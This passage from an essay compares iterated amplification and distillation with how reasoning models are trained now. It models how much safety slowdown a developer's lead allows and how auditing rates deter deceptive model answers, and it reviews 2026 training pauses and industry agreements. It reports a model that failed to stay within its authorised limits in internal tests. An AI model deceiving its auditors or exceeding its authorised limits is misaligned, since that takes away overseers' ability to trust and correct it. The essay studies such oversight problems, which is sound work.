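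Better use of thinking time also reduces the computation needed for each answer. In the same study, refining one attempt repeatedly was more accurate than a majority vote among separate attempts, and used 68.6% fewer tokens. Yin and colleagues found that training on shorter correct answers reduced the average output length by 7.8%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, their model also scored 6.6 points higher than a comparison model that wrote about 700 more tokens. Amplification still takes extra computation each time it is used, but researchers are finding ways to reduce the amount.

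A refinement loop with no outside check still has a limit on its accuracy. Suppose each refinement fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Accuracy then settles at f/(f + b). If f is 20% and b is 5%, it settles at 80%, however many times the model refines its answer. In the idealised version, distillation only brings the first attempt closer to the accuracy the original model would have reached by refining forever. Yudkowsky's imagined Go network had the same kind of limit.

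The resemblance to IDA is in how these systems gain ability, and it mostly ends when we look at the safeguards:

| | IDA | Reasoning models trained in these ways |
|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | A person working with copies of the latest model | Longer thinking, repeated attempts or a view of the correct solution |
| Standard for a good answer | The way the person combines and judges the parts | An answer key, a checking program or the model's own later attempt |
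| Check on the model's reasons | A stronger team questions the model and examines its internals | None as part of the loop |
| Questions nobody can check | The team judges them by splitting them up | Usually left out of training, or judged by the model itself |

Developers may add safety training and monitoring separately, but the loop doesn't require a trusted overseer at each round or give any reason to expect the next model to remain corrigible. Its success is good evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can be competitive when a program can check answers. Most of the extra work in IDA is human judgement and oversight, which these methods leave out.

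### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose a development cycle normally takes T weeks, and a developer leads its nearest rival by L weeks. If a safe method makes the cycle s times as long, the developer still finishes no later than the rival as long as sT is at most T + L. The affordable slowdown is therefore

$$s = 1 + \frac{L}{T}$$

Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks. The median time at the top of the index is seven weeks, which is a rough proxy for L. If we assume a 26-week cycle, the largest tolerable slowdown is 1 + 7/26, or about 1.27. A 13-week cycle would give 1.54 and a 52-week cycle 1.13.

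This is far below the limits in the 2018 exchange. With a 26-week cycle, a tenfold slowdown would require a lead of about four and a half years, and a twentyfold slowdown about nine and a half. If the safe method adds seven weeks to every cycle, the developer also uses up its lead in the first cycle and has none left for later ones.

The proxy could be wrong in either direction. A company may keep a stronger model private, or its next model may take first place from its current one, so its real lead could be longer than seven weeks. A rival may also be closer than the index indicates if its best model is still in training. A developer with spare computers could double the computation in a training run without making the run take twice as long.

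Still, if all oversight added time, the estimate would leave room for little of it. Suppose generating one answer takes one call, these calls take up the whole cycle, and the team audits a random share q of the answers at m calls each. The slowdown is 1 + mq. The team could audit about one answer in 2,900 with a full 781-call tree, or one in 22 if distilled models reduced an audit to six calls.

That difference in auditing rates changes the penalty needed to deter deception. If auditors catch 90% of the deceptive answers they check, the penalty has to exceed about 3,200 times the gain from deception at the lower rate, but only about 24 times at the higher rate. Distilled overseers that take little compute to run could therefore make IDA's safeguards practical, if people can trust those overseers.

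### Pauses and agreements

In 2026 developers sometimes gave up more time than a simple race model would predict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The two-week pause alone would fit within the estimated slack, since it is about 8% of a 26-week cycle. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI paused training again in September and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

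These delays followed serious incidents or bad test results, so they don't show that a company would accept a slower method in every cycle. Rivals also kept going. Google announced a new model on 30 September, days after OpenAI's latest pause (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 9to5Google, 2026).

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This requirement for a lead is close to the condition in the post on Olah's views, and a typical lead of seven weeks may not meet it.

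Coordination would allow a larger slowdown because a delay shared by everyone doesn't use up anyone's lead. If all developers agreed to wait D weeks, the slowdown a developer could accept without falling behind would become 1 + (L + D)/T. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. The pace of progress, which determines how much time a safe method has, remains unsettled.

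Governments haven't settled this either, since neither of two recent agreements sets a common delay. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as relying on companies to police themselves. The United States and China have agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

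Without a shared delay, developers have a strong reason to train models directly and add only the checks they can finish within a few weeks. Automated audits and tools for reading internals are the easiest to fit into that time. Requiring a person to understand each finding is practical only where decisions are few and slow. A shared delay of 26 weeks would raise the slowdown developers could accept without falling behind from a factor of 1.27 to 2.27. The six-call team could then audit about one answer in five, and people would have another half-year to study what the model had learned before having to act on it.
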